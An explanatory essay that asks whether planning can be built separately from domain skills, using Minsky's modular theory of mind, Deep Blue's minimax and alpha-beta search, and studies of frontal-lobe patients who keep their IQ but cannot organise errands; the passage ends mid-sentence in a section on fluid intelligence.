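# Can Planning Be Built Separately from Skills? What Chess Machines, Brain Injuries and Language Models Show

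## What it would mean for planning to be a separate ability

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by working out in advance where they lead. People can plan in almost any subject they know something about, while most computer programs can do so in one subject at most. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about why people can plan so broadly. Some hold that the ability to plan, and to combine many skills towards a goal, is a component that engineers could build on its own and attach to programs that each do one thing well. Others hold that this ability comes only with broad competence and so can't be built separately. Chess has been the traditional test case since 1979, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat any human player would need general intelligence. Programs that could only play chess later beat the best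 human players.

Suppose a chess club asks its secretary to organise a weekend tournament on a budget of 3,000 euros. The secretary needs to know enough chess to settle disputes at the board, and must also book a hall, write to players and draw up a timetable. Now suppose the club replaces the secretary with a perfect narrow system for each skill, where a narrow system is one that can do only one kind of task. The chess program never loses. The booking program gets the best price for any hall that someone names, the letter program writes a flawless letter on any subject to any address it is given, and the timetable program fits any number of rounds into any number of hours.

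Nothing happens when all four programs are switched on. None of them determines whether to book the hall first, since the letters have to include the address, or to send the letters first, since the replies show how big a hall to book. None of them divides the 3,000 euros between rent and prizes. If the hall burns down, the letter program will keep inviting people to it.

The missing work is integration, which means deciding which skills a task needs, in what order, and fitting their results together. The part of a mind or system that would do this is its executive, which sets subgoals, assigns work to skills and detects when a plan has failed. An engineer today would probably use a language model as the executive. This is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. It would run inside a harness, software that gives it tools and memory and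 runs it in a loop. Such a system might well organize the tournament, but the theoretical question would remain open. The model's training text also covered halls, letters and chess players, so an observer could not easily tell whether it succeeded through a talent for planning or through all that knowledge.

### The part that stays the same

Planning has a compact mathematical form. Write *a* for a sequence of actions and *s* for an outcome. Let P(*s* | *a*) be the probability of outcome *s* if one carries out *a*, and let V(*s*) be how good that outcome is. The best plan is then

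*a*\* = the sequence *a* that maximises Σ P(*s* | *a*) × V(*s*), summing over all outcomes *s*.

For each sequence of actions, the planner multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the sequence with the largest total. The probabilities come from a world model, which is a system's representation of what each action would lead to. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) proposed that something is a good model of a car, for a given person, to the extent that it helps that person answer questions about the car. By this test, a toy car can be a good model, and so can some mechanisms in the person's head.

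The secretary is comparing two plans. She can book the large hall now and then write to the players, or she can write first, wait three weeks, and book whichever available hall best fits the replies. She thinks it equally likely that sixty players or only thirty will want to come. She values a large hall with sixty players at 10, and the same hall half empty, with the prize money spent on rent, at 3. A small hall with thirty players and decent prizes is worth 6, and a small hall with thirty people turned away is worth 4. Booking now therefore scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. The score for waiting depends on the chance that the large hall will still be free. If the chance is 0.7, waiting scores 0.5 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4) + 0.5 × 6 = 7.1, and she should wait. If the chance is 0.4, waiting scores 6.2, and she should book now.

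The two cases differ only in one fact about a hall, and the maximising is the same in both. It would also change little if the outcomes were chess positions, the world model were the rules of the game plus an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply, and V were an estimate of who is winning. In both domains, the maximising can be done by search, an algorithm that examines possible action sequences one after another and compares their outcomes. A simple search algorithm fits on a page of code. But nobody can take the rest of the formula from chess, which doesn't provide the odds on the hall or the worth of a prize relative to the annoyance of thirty disappointed players. The dispute about separate planning is therefore mostly about how much of competence lies in the maximising rather than in the model and the valuation. If nearly all of it lies in the model and the valuation, a separate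 planner is possible but almost useless.

The maximising is the same in every domain only in theory, though. Ten options at each of twelve steps make a trillion sequences, and no organiser examines them all. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, cite proofs that classical planning is intractable in the worst case and that planning under uncertainty faces equally severe barriers. They infer that a specialised agent can avoid these barriers by exploiting the structure of the limited range of environments and goals it has to handle. If so, a usable search already contains knowledge of its domain, namely which sequences it can skip.

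The formula also starts from a list of actions but doesn't include a way to produce that list. Maximising can only select an action already on the list, so somebody has to think of asking the local school for its gymnasium before the formula can choose it.

### Three senses of "separable"

People who call planning separable from skills may be making any of three claims, and they sometimes offer evidence for one as if it supported another. The first, dissociation, is that one ability is present where the other is missing. The second, attachability, is that engineers can build the two separately and then join them. The third, portability, is that the same planner works in a new domain without being rebuilt.

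Dissociation is the easiest to find. *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes it in both directions. It says that many mental conditions impair particular skills but leave general intelligence intact, while Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had an impressive skill but no general intelligence. If a stroke left a chess master's game intact but destroyed her ability to plan a day out, her case would establish dissociation but nothing about attachability, since surgeons have no way to add the missing ability to her brain.

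Planning can be attachable without being portable. The club secretary, who plays no chess, can hire a grandmaster as arbiter and so combine her planning with chess skill that someone else developed separately. Yet she may be helpless if she is put in charge of a field hospital. Conversely, a woman who plans well in every field she studies has portable planning, even if nobody could ever transfer it to someone else.

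### The executive as one more module

Minsky's *The Society of Mind* is the classic statement of the modular view. It describes a mind as many small processes, called agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. His running example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on three others: one chooses a place to start, one adds a block, and one checks whether the tower is high enough. The block-adding agent in turn switches on agents for finding a block, getting it and putting it on top. Minsky wrote that Builder itself contains no knowledge of towers, only a few switches that turn other agents on and off, so the ability to build a tower comes from how the agents are connected.

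Minsky gave an example of how much difference even a very simple executive of this kind might make. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had shown that young children who watch water being poured from a wide jar into a tall, thin one say there is now more of it. Minsky credits his collaborator Seymour Papert with an explanation in which the child has three relevant agents. Tall answers "more", Thin answers "less", and Confined, which registers that no water came or went, answers "same". The younger child ranks them, with Tall at the top. The older child has the same three agents and two new managers over them. A manager called Appearance passes on the answer from Tall or Thin when only one of them is active, and gives no answer when they conflict. A manager called History then gives the answer from Confined. The older child answers correctly without having acquired a new way of measuring water.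 Minsky called the general lesson Papert's Principle, which holds that some of the most crucial steps in mental growth consist in acquiring "new administrative ways to use what one already knows".

This is about as strong a case as theory can make for an executive that develops separately from the skills it manages. But Minsky himself noted that the child's judgement gets worse if Tall is put under the same manager as Confined instead of Thin, so whatever forms the groups must use information about the skills in them. Minsky's society also has managers at every level rather than a single executive, each with a little knowledge of when to use what. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) contrasts this with the earlier view of Allen Newell, another founder of the field, who wrote in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net" and carrying one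 context with it. Newell's problem solver looks far more like a planner that could be separated from its skills. Minsky and Papert gave up on that view after several years of trying to make a robot stack blocks, a job that took hundreds of small programs and on which no single method worked well by itself. However, Singh also observes that few people have tried to implement much of Minsky's theory, so it has had little testing as engineering.

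Commenters debated a blunter version of the modular view under *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a LessWrong post about research funding for artificial general intelligence (AGI). One claimed that narrow systems are poorly suited to gradual improvement because they eventually meet a problem they cannot solve. Another, citing Minsky, answered that one could add a module that solves it and a "supervisory module" to arbitrate between the old module and the new one. A critic replied that one can keep adding modules for driving, walking, stacking small objects and playing the guitar, but once somebody needs to talk to the machine, someone has to write a conversation module, and the driving module does not help with that. A defender of the modular view objected that human intelligence evolved this way, through haphazard additions to the brain of a fish. The response was that evolution does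 not work as engineers do and had a few million years.

The reply seems right about supervisors that only arbitrate. If a sponsor offers to pay the chess club in wine, such a supervisor can at best register that no module deals in wine. Joining the modules also creates a problem for the programmer. *Selling Nonapples*, a LessWrong post critical of robots built from many independent local modules, argues that the more modules there are, the harder it is to judge whether a local rule, such as lifting a leg higher on meeting an obstacle, will make the whole robot behave sensibly.

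A better answer for the modular view is a module that acquires skills. A commenter on Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) suggested that this would be the nearest thing to a "general intelligence module". It would not be intelligent in general, but would produce specialised modules as needed. K. Eric Drexler similarly proposed building general capability from specialised services, one of which develops new services. Armstrong had already seen the difficulty that an ability to write any program on demand might require a general understanding of problems, which is very nearly what the module was supposed to replace.

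### Whether an executive needs to know everything

Armstrong's worry applies more widely, because choosing subgoals takes knowledge of the subject, and an executive without broad knowledge would have no basis for choosing. Another commenter under his post gave the example of an expedition like Columbus's. The planner has to decide how much time to spend courting royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, and work out how each of these affects the others. Narrow predictors can handle the question in each domain, but something still has to weigh the answers against one another.

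Minsky's example of building with blocks raises the same problem. An agent that looks for a free block must not pick one that is holding up the tower, so it has to take account of what the whole system is trying to do. Adults call this common sense, but Minsky thought the term hid an enormous stock of practical ideas, rules and exceptions, with thousands or perhaps millions of small processes at work whenever people plan and predict. If he was right, planning depends on a great deal of knowledge. *Intelligence modules*, also on LessWrong, argues that a general intelligence built to understand language would be easy to convert to another purpose by changing its motivation, whereas one narrow module would probably be hard to turn into another. Making specialists from a general intelligence would then be much easier than building a general intelligence from specialists.

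The argument still has a gap. It shows that an executive must have access to knowledge, but access might mean asking. The secretary need not know the odds on the large hall if the booking program can supply them. She cannot get the values in her calculation (10, 3, 6 and 4) from any specialist, because nobody specialises in comparing an empty hall with a disappointed player. She also has to know that the hall is worth asking about. How much knowledge she needs to set the values and to know what to ask about is, I think, the part of the dispute that argument alone has not settled, and the two camps differ over it by orders of magnitude.

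### Doubts about "general"

Alexander (2021), in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the distinction between narrow and general AI a "spook", useful as terminology but confusing to anyone who takes it for a real boundary. A formula that recommends parole based on the seriousness of a crime and the offender's age cannot play chess, and a program that has learned Go can play only Go. But the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, could learn chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It could not learn to design rockets, because that is not a game it can play against itself millions of times. Alexander thinks there is no sensible answer to whether such an algorithm is narrow or general. He expects learning algorithms to broaden gradually, from board games to video games, to writing and art, to whole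 careers, and eventually to acting in the world in pursuit of long-term goals.

On this account, nobody needs to build an executive, because one develops as a basic learning system is scaled up. Alexander's main evidence is that human brains look much like rat brains, only bigger, which suggests that scale is enough. But he is unsure about human motivation and attention. They may appear by themselves when a system trains on tasks that demand them, or they may depend on structures people are born with, and he considers them the part most likely to need a real conceptual advance. Keeping hold of a goal and deciding what to attend to next are a large part of what an executive does, so his leading exception closely resembles one. A continuum of learning algorithms is therefore compatible with a separate executive.

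Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that even people are not general. They say humans specialize in the tasks that mattered for their survival, and feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player in history, but he plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have too little of all three, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

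That answer is true but may not matter much. The paper relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which establish that no single method is best for every problem. Armstrong had dismissed these theorems years earlier as uninteresting here, because nobody needs a system that does well in all possible environments, only in most of those that occur. A planner that could run a tournament, a hospital and an expedition would be portable enough for anyone, however badly it did across all computable functions. The paper's practical advice fits the idea that a planner can be attached to separate skills. It recommends building the strongest specialists possible and, where necessary, combining them into systems whose coordination is "engineered rather than assumed", and it counts on world models to make planning possible. It does not say how much the coordinator would have to know.

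Armstrong himself doubted that "general intelligence" names one thing at all. Machines had succeeded at chess, *Jeopardy!* and driving without it, and he thought this record should lower confidence in the idea. He offered a toy model in which every mind has a score for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three. Suppose that minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialized mind is the best one to build. Then suppose that different kinds of intelligence join badly, so that combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) yields only (21, 21, 5). The combination has a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone, which is what a failure of attachability would look like. He chose the numbers to illustrate this possibility and did not base them on measurements.

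The best objection came from Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum. Dai pointed out that humans can specialise in hundreds of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never produced a specialist, and asked why building a general mind and letting it specialise succeeded first if it is such a poor method. Armstrong conceded that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way" and questioned only whether each further increment would help as much. This concession leaves room for the modular view, because if the minimum is small, a modest executive attached to one overwhelming skill could already be formidable. Armstrong ended by suggesting that the most effective and dangerous kind of AI might have this design.

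## Deep Blue and the prediction that chess needed general intelligence

Hofstadter made his prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about self-reference in mathematics, art and music. He thought that some programs might eventually beat anyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and not programs that could only play chess. One of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

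He had a serious reason for this. Real intelligence, he wrote, depends on a "total overview capacity", an ability to "jump out of the system" roughly as well as people can. A chess player uses this ability when she notices that her opponent always goes wrong in quiet positions, or that the game is no longer worth finishing. Such thoughts are about the game, and no move on the board expresses them. Another passage from the book, which appears in Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes*, contrasts a standard chess program, which does not monitor itself and has no ideas about where its moves come from, with an imagined program that has ideas about its own ideas. Set out in steps, the argument is:

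1. A program that can beat anyone at chess must have real intelligence.
2. Real intelligence depends on the capacity to step outside the system one is working in and survey it.
3. Nobody can confine a program with this capacity to one subject, since it can step outside chess as well.
4. So a program that can beat anyone at chess will be a program of general intelligence.

If the argument is sound, the best possible planning in one domain requires general ability. Hofstadter seems to have taken the first premise for granted, because at the time he thought playing chess was as creative as composing music.

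### How Deep Blue chose its moves

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. It searched a game tree, which starts from the position on the board. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, which branches again for each possible reply. Programmers call one move by one player a half-move. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. With 35 at every turn, there are 35 lines of play after one half-move, 1,225 after two, 42,875 after three and 35⁴ = 1,500,625 after four.

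No machine can follow every line to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. A crude one adds up the values of the pieces. In hundredths of a pawn, a knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. Better ones also account for factors such as the safety of the king. The program then works back up the tree using a procedure called minimax, taking the highest number when it is the program's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's.

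Most of the positions that minimax examines cannot affect its result. Suppose White has fully examined one move and knows that it guarantees a score of 3. White then examines a second move and finds that Black's first reply limits White to 2. Black's other 34 replies cannot raise that score, because Black can always choose the first, so White can reject the move without examining them. Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree and arrives at the same score as the full search.

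The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves, because finding a strong reply early rules out a bad move immediately. Even if it always examines the best move first, a program searching four half-moves ahead must show both that the position is worth at least its score to White and that it is worth no more. For the first, it follows White's best moves against every Black reply, which takes 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 1,225 lines. For the second, it follows Black's best replies to every White move, which takes 35 × 1 × 35 × 1 = 1,225 lines. One line belongs to both sets, so the total is 1,225 + 1,225 − 1 = 2,449, about a six-hundredth of the full tree. At any depth, perfect ordering cuts the number of lines to roughly the square root of the full number, so a program can search about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

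Deep Blue was much faster than earlier chess machines. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalled that one of his original goals, while working on a predecessor, was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, a leading chess machine of the early 1980s, ran about a thousand times faster. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the designers' full account, reports an average of 126 million positions a second for the longer searches of the 1997 match, and a maximum sustained speed of 330 million. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human rate at two positions a second. A three-minute search by Deep Blue covered all moves to an average depth of 12.2 half-moves and followed checks and threats much deeper. At its average speed, and with 35 moves per position, searching twelve half-moves would take about 850 years without pruning and about half a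 minute with perfect pruning.

### The premise that failed

Deep Blue could beat the world champion at chess but could do nothing else, so the claim that beating anyone at chess takes real intelligence was false. The rest of the argument may still be true: real intelligence may need an overview capacity, and it may be impossible to confine a program with that capacity to chess.

Deep Blue managed without this capacity because almost everything a planner needs in chess is given in advance. The rules determine which moves are legal and what position each one produces. Both players see the whole board, which is why Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, calls chess a "100 percent information game" and therefore directly open to computing power. A circuit laid out as an eight-by-eight array, like a chessboard, generated Deep Blue's list of possible moves. Deep Blue never had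 to choose which problem to work on, because its only task was to find the next move.

Deep Blue did monitor itself in a limited way. Campbell and colleagues describe two time targets for each move. If the score of the best move had fallen by 15 points or more since the previous round of search, the machine searched past its normal target, for up to about a third of its remaining time. In a human player this would look like noticing trouble and stopping to think. But the designers had chosen what to monitor, how large a fall mattered and the only possible response, which was to search longer.

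Hofstadter gave up the same premise. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won the opening game of its first match against Kasparov, he told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it did not. He said that Kasparov might well be a deep thinker, but that one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

### The people who stepped outside the game

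In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis defended part of Hofstadter's idea. He agreed that events had thoroughly disproved the prediction. Deep Blue could play chess but could not work out whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or define checkmate. But he thought the 1996 match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" about the power of moving between levels, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them.

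A year later Kasparov lost, which made that evidence much weaker. Davis had already written that even if a later program defeated human abstraction within a chess match, a reasoner who can abstract would still be immeasurably more creative and adaptive than one who cannot. That may be true, but a chess match can no longer support the claim.

The preparations for the rematch support it better. Campbell and colleagues studied the 1996 games and designed new features to correct specific faults in the machine's play. They also took on the grandmaster Joel Benjamin as a consultant after he had beaten a small version of the machine 2–0. They judged the search good enough and spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. So the engineers stepped outside the system and surveyed it for the machine, before the rematch. It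 is uncertain how much their survey contributed to the result, since they also more than doubled the number of chess chips.

Kasparov reports that people did this work during play in a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several groups of grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov credits their skill at directing the computers to examine particular positions very deeply. This is a modest example of attachability, since the people chose what to examine and the machines did the search. It was a single event, though, and engines have become much stronger since, so the people in a similar team might add little today.

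### Whether Deep Blue planned

Many people concluded that a machine this narrow has no bearing on general ability. Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. Hofstadter later took a similar view, asking in an interview excerpted by Longreads, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He meant that nobody had learned from the victory how Kasparov, or any other person, understands a chessboard.

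This is a fair complaint about psychology, but a planner need not work as people do. A better reason for doubt is that the word "planning" may overstate what the machine did. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 warning about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is then inclined to believe that the program understands. McDermott suggested naming the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still found the claim convincing. Deep Blue passes this test for planning because, whatever its search is called, it compared sequences of actions by working out where each would lead, and chose among them well enough to beat the world champion. Strong planning can therefore exist in a narrow system.

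It does not follow that general planning is easy to add to other systems, because most of Deep Blue's design was specific to chess. One of its tables scored rooks according to whether an enemy pawn stood on the same file, what defended that pawn and how close the file was to the centre. Its chips also detected pins, trapped knights and weak pawns. They could use this information only to adjust a score, but Davis's remark that the machine knew "astonishingly little about chess" is still too strong. The search relied on chess too, since the chips tried captures before other moves and the software looked further along lines with forced replies. Without the parts specific to chess, only minimax and alpha-beta pruning remain, which researchers had known for decades and which had not produced a general planner.

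Experts disagreed about how far search alone could go. Regan recounts two forecasts from 1990. Hans Berliner, who had built a rival machine, and his colleagues concluded that deeper search without more knowledge would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future. Hsu and his colleagues projected that a basic search of 14 or 15 half-moves, with extensions, would achieve an Elo rating of 3400. Kasparov's peak rating was 2851, and a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. In Regan's judgement, Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts. Its performance does not settle the disagreement, because its designers had increased both search and knowledge. Compared with their 1988 machine, Deep Blue searched roughly a hundred times faster and had 38 groups of evaluation features instead of four.

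### First steps and accumulated successes

Deep Blue troubled Hofstadter more than "so what?" suggests. SuperSummary's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to a book by Hofstadter's former student Mitchell, describes a meeting at Google where Hofstadter told researchers he was terrified. He had once believed human-level AI was far off, and progress in chess, culminating in Deep Blue, had first shaken that belief. But if chess takes no thought, it is unclear why a machine that plays it should bring thinking machines any closer.

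The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected the claim that AI has been moving along a continuum since its earliest programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards the goal. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell restates the fallacy as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, and gives the celebration of Deep Blue as a "first step" among her examples. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the supposed continuum leaves out the obstacle of common sense. She also explains that chess was a tempting measure of progress because people find it hard. They find it easy to walk down a crowded pavement, but for machines the reverse has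 tended to be true.

The later history of chess programs supports Dreyfus, at least within chess. By 2009 a program on a phone could score 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament against human players, and Regan cites engine ratings of up to 3230. Gaining hundreds of rating points did not give these programs any ability outside the game.

The case that progress on narrow tasks accumulates rests on what engineers can reuse. A LessWrong post, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, grants that the first-step fallacy is real but argues that solving chess gave access to a whole class of similar tasks. It cites how quickly DeepMind went from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which learned several kinds of game. Regan credits the chess projects with a broader range of advances, from heuristic search to massively parallel computing. In a forum thread about Mitchell's paper, *Why AI is Harder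 Than We Think* (2021), Richard Ngo agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data and tasks with very little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was a step towards general intelligence, because it could learn new tasks from a few examples.

Dreyfus's argument shows that an improvement need not be a step towards general intelligence, but it doesn't show that no improvement is. The monkey analogy works because a rocket engineer can't use anything the monkey did. But a programmer working on another board game could use much of the Deep Blue team's work, because that game would also have a list of legal moves, known consequences and an undisputed result. The same programmer would have to supply all three for the club's tournament.

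## People who lose the ability to organise tasks but keep their intelligence test scores

Deep Blue planned very well within one game but could organise nothing else. Some people with injuries to the frontal lobes, at the front of the brain, have nearly the opposite profile. They can talk, calculate and do well on an intelligence test, but they cannot get through a short list of errands. If an injury can remove the ability to organise tasks but leave other skills intact, the two must be at least partly distinct in the human brain. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have argued for more than thirty years about whether this is what has happened to these patients.

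Shallice and Burgess (1991) described the best-known cases in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*. Their three patients had head injuries involving the prefrontal cortex, which lies in front of the brain areas that control movement. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various tests for frontal lobe damage. According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, standard tests can easily miss the problem because they rarely require anyone to plan for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks. The examiner presents each problem and announces when to go on to the next, and so does much of the organising for the patient.

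### Six easy tasks in fifteen minutes

Shallice and Burgess therefore devised two tests that leave this work to the patient. The Six Elements Test gives a person fifteen minutes to divide among six tasks, switching whenever they like. *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes an adapted version with two sets each of picture naming, arithmetic and dictation, and a rule that restricts how people may switch between them. The score depends on how many of the six tasks a person attempts while keeping to the rules. None of the tasks is hard, so the difficulty lies in switching between them without a cue.

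The Multiple Errands Test took place among the shops of Lamb's Conduit Street, near the National Hospital in London. Patients had to buy a few items, such as a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles, be at a particular place at a certain time, and find out the information they needed to send a postcard. They had to follow rules throughout, including one to spend as little money as possible.

All three patients had severe difficulties with both tests, and they typically spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients formed the right intentions but could not reactivate them after a delay unless something in front of them reminded them. A person looking at a sheet of sums is reminded to do more sums, but not to go and name some pictures. A club secretary with this problem might decide at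 nine o'clock to ring the hall at noon, but carry on writing letters when noon comes.

On this explanation, the patients could make plans but failed to carry them out. An abstract in the proceedings of the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* reports the same pattern in people with damage to the left frontal lobe. They did badly on a modified Six Elements Test because they broke its rules, although their strategies were sound. So "loss of planning" describes some of these patients only loosely. They may still be able to work out the best sequence of actions, which is planning in the strict sense, but lack the part of the executive that keeps them following a chosen plan.

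The human executive also seems to have several parts, which is closer to Minsky's many managers than to Newell's single problem solver. *The cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates of multitasking* (Burgess and colleagues, 2000) assessed task learning, memory for the task and planning separately in 60 people with brain lesions and 60 controls of similar age and IQ. *Strategy application disorder* (Burgess, 2000), a review, concluded that separate frontal regions, including area 10 at the very front of the brain, make their own contributions to multitasking. It also found that performance on multitasking tests did not always match performance on two of the most common executive tests.

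### Skills that run without supervision

Shallice could explain such cases with a model of control that he had published with the psychologist Donald Norman in 1986. Shallice and Cipolotti describe its two levels in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*. The lower level, contention scheduling, selects among well-learned routines and can handle familiar situations alone. When a situation is not routine, a Supervisory System in the prefrontal cortex strengthens some of these routines. Like Minsky's Builder, it acts only through other processes.

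If an injury disables the upper level, the routines should run by themselves, and in some patients they do. A patient may pick up a pack of cards and start dealing even though the doctor has asked for something else. Neurologists call this utilisation behaviour. The patient still knows how to deal, and the sight of the cards is enough to start it.

Dynamic aphasia, a rare language disorder, is a subtler example. People who have it can form correct sentences but have great trouble choosing what to say. Shallice and Cipolotti describe a patient known as ANG, who did worse when she had more alternatives to choose from. Asked to make up sentences containing a given word, she succeeded with 26 of 28 proper names, such as "Hitler", but with only 14 of 28 common words, such as "sea", which suggest many possible sentences. She could describe all 34 simple scenes she was shown, such as a girl skating,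 but failed all six times she had to make up a sentence about a pictured object, such as a telephone.

ANG's difficulty may be confined to language, although it looks like the loss of a general ability to choose among options. In a study of 40 patients with frontal lobe damage, those with damage on the left side produced only a little over half as many words beginning with a given letter as those with damage on the right. Yet the two groups did equally well at inventing designs and thinking of uses for a brick. Shallice and Cipolotti infer that part of the process of deciding what to say is specific to language, which would mean that at least one of the brain's executive functions can't be used for other skills.

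### Duncan's objection

The neuroscientist John Duncan thought instead that patients with normal IQs and disorganised lives had lost some general ability, and that the IQ tests had missed the loss. Some parts of a standard IQ test, such as vocabulary, measure crystallised intelligence, which is the knowledge a person has acquired. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems. The Culture Fair test measures it by having people continue a series of geometrical figures, find the odd one out, complete a pattern or match spatial relations. Scores on such tests are among the best predictors of the general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. A later section discusses whether AI models also have a general factor.

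In 1995 Duncan, Burgess and Hazel Emslie reported on patients with frontal lobe damage who scored well above average on a standard IQ test but more than twenty points lower on the Culture Fair test. This suggests that the patients had kept what they knew but lost much of their ability to deal with anything new. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* treats this as an explanation for the old puzzle of normal IQ after frontal damage, but also cites a study by Daniel Tranel and colleagues that found no link between frontal lesions and lower scores on a reasoning test with visual patterns.

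Duncan also studied a failure he called goal neglect, in which people understand and remember an instruction but do not act on it. In a 1996 experiment, pairs of characters appeared side by side on a screen, and people read aloud the letters on one side while ignoring any digits. Towards the end of each run, a plus or minus sign showed which side to read next. Some people carried on as if no sign had appeared, although they could repeat the rule correctly afterwards. Goal neglect was common in frontal patients and in healthy people with low fluid intelligence scores. Shallice and Burgess had observed much the same thing in their patients. But Duncan's healthy participants had no injury to a special organising faculty, which suggested to him that both groups were short of general ability.

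Duncan linked general ability to a set of brain regions that become more active whenever a task gets harder, whether it involves perception, memory or choosing a response. According to *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions*, this multiple-demand network includes parts of the frontal lobes and a strip of the parietal lobe further back. Recordings from monkeys suggest how it could serve so many tasks, because the same frontal cells represent different things depending on what the current task requires. Duncan proposed that these regions build a temporary model of the task, containing its rules, stimuli, responses and rewards. On this account, new and complicated problems put the most strain on the model, so tests that use them would be the best measure of general ability.

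This proposal could be a stronger form of the modular view, because a system that reconfigures itself for any task and holds little knowledge of its own would be a portable executive. But Duncan denies that people can lose the executive and keep their general intelligence, since he thinks the executive makes up much of that intelligence.

### Which deficits remain

Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010) tested the two accounts in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*. If frontal patients do badly at a task only because their fluid intelligence has fallen, they should do as well as healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. They should do worse than those people if they have also lost a specific ability.

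The comparison can also distinguish two theories of general intelligence. Charles Spearman, who introduced the idea of a general factor, thought it reflected one process that contributes to every task. Godfrey Thomson thought an intelligence score was an average over many separate abilities. Suppose there are only two abilities, X and Y, and the fluid intelligence score is their mean. A patient starts with 115 in both, and an injury reduces X to 85. Her mean is now 100, so the researchers compare her with a healthy person who scores 100 in both. On Thomson's theory, she should be 15 points worse at X and 15 points better at Y. On Spearman's, she should match the healthy person on both if the injury has harmed only the general process.

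In their first experiment, Roca and colleagues tested 44 patients with frontal lesions and 33 healthy people with the same estimated IQ as the patients had before their injuries, about 110. One task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number of items without being told which to use. After six correct sorts in a row, the rule changes and they must discover the new one by trial and error. The patients did worse than the healthy group, but the difference disappeared once the researchers took fluid intelligence into account. The location of the damage within the frontal lobes also made no difference. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014) adds two more tests on which fluid intelligence entirely explains frontal deficits, including verbal fluency, in which people produce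 as many words as they can from a category, such as words beginning with F.

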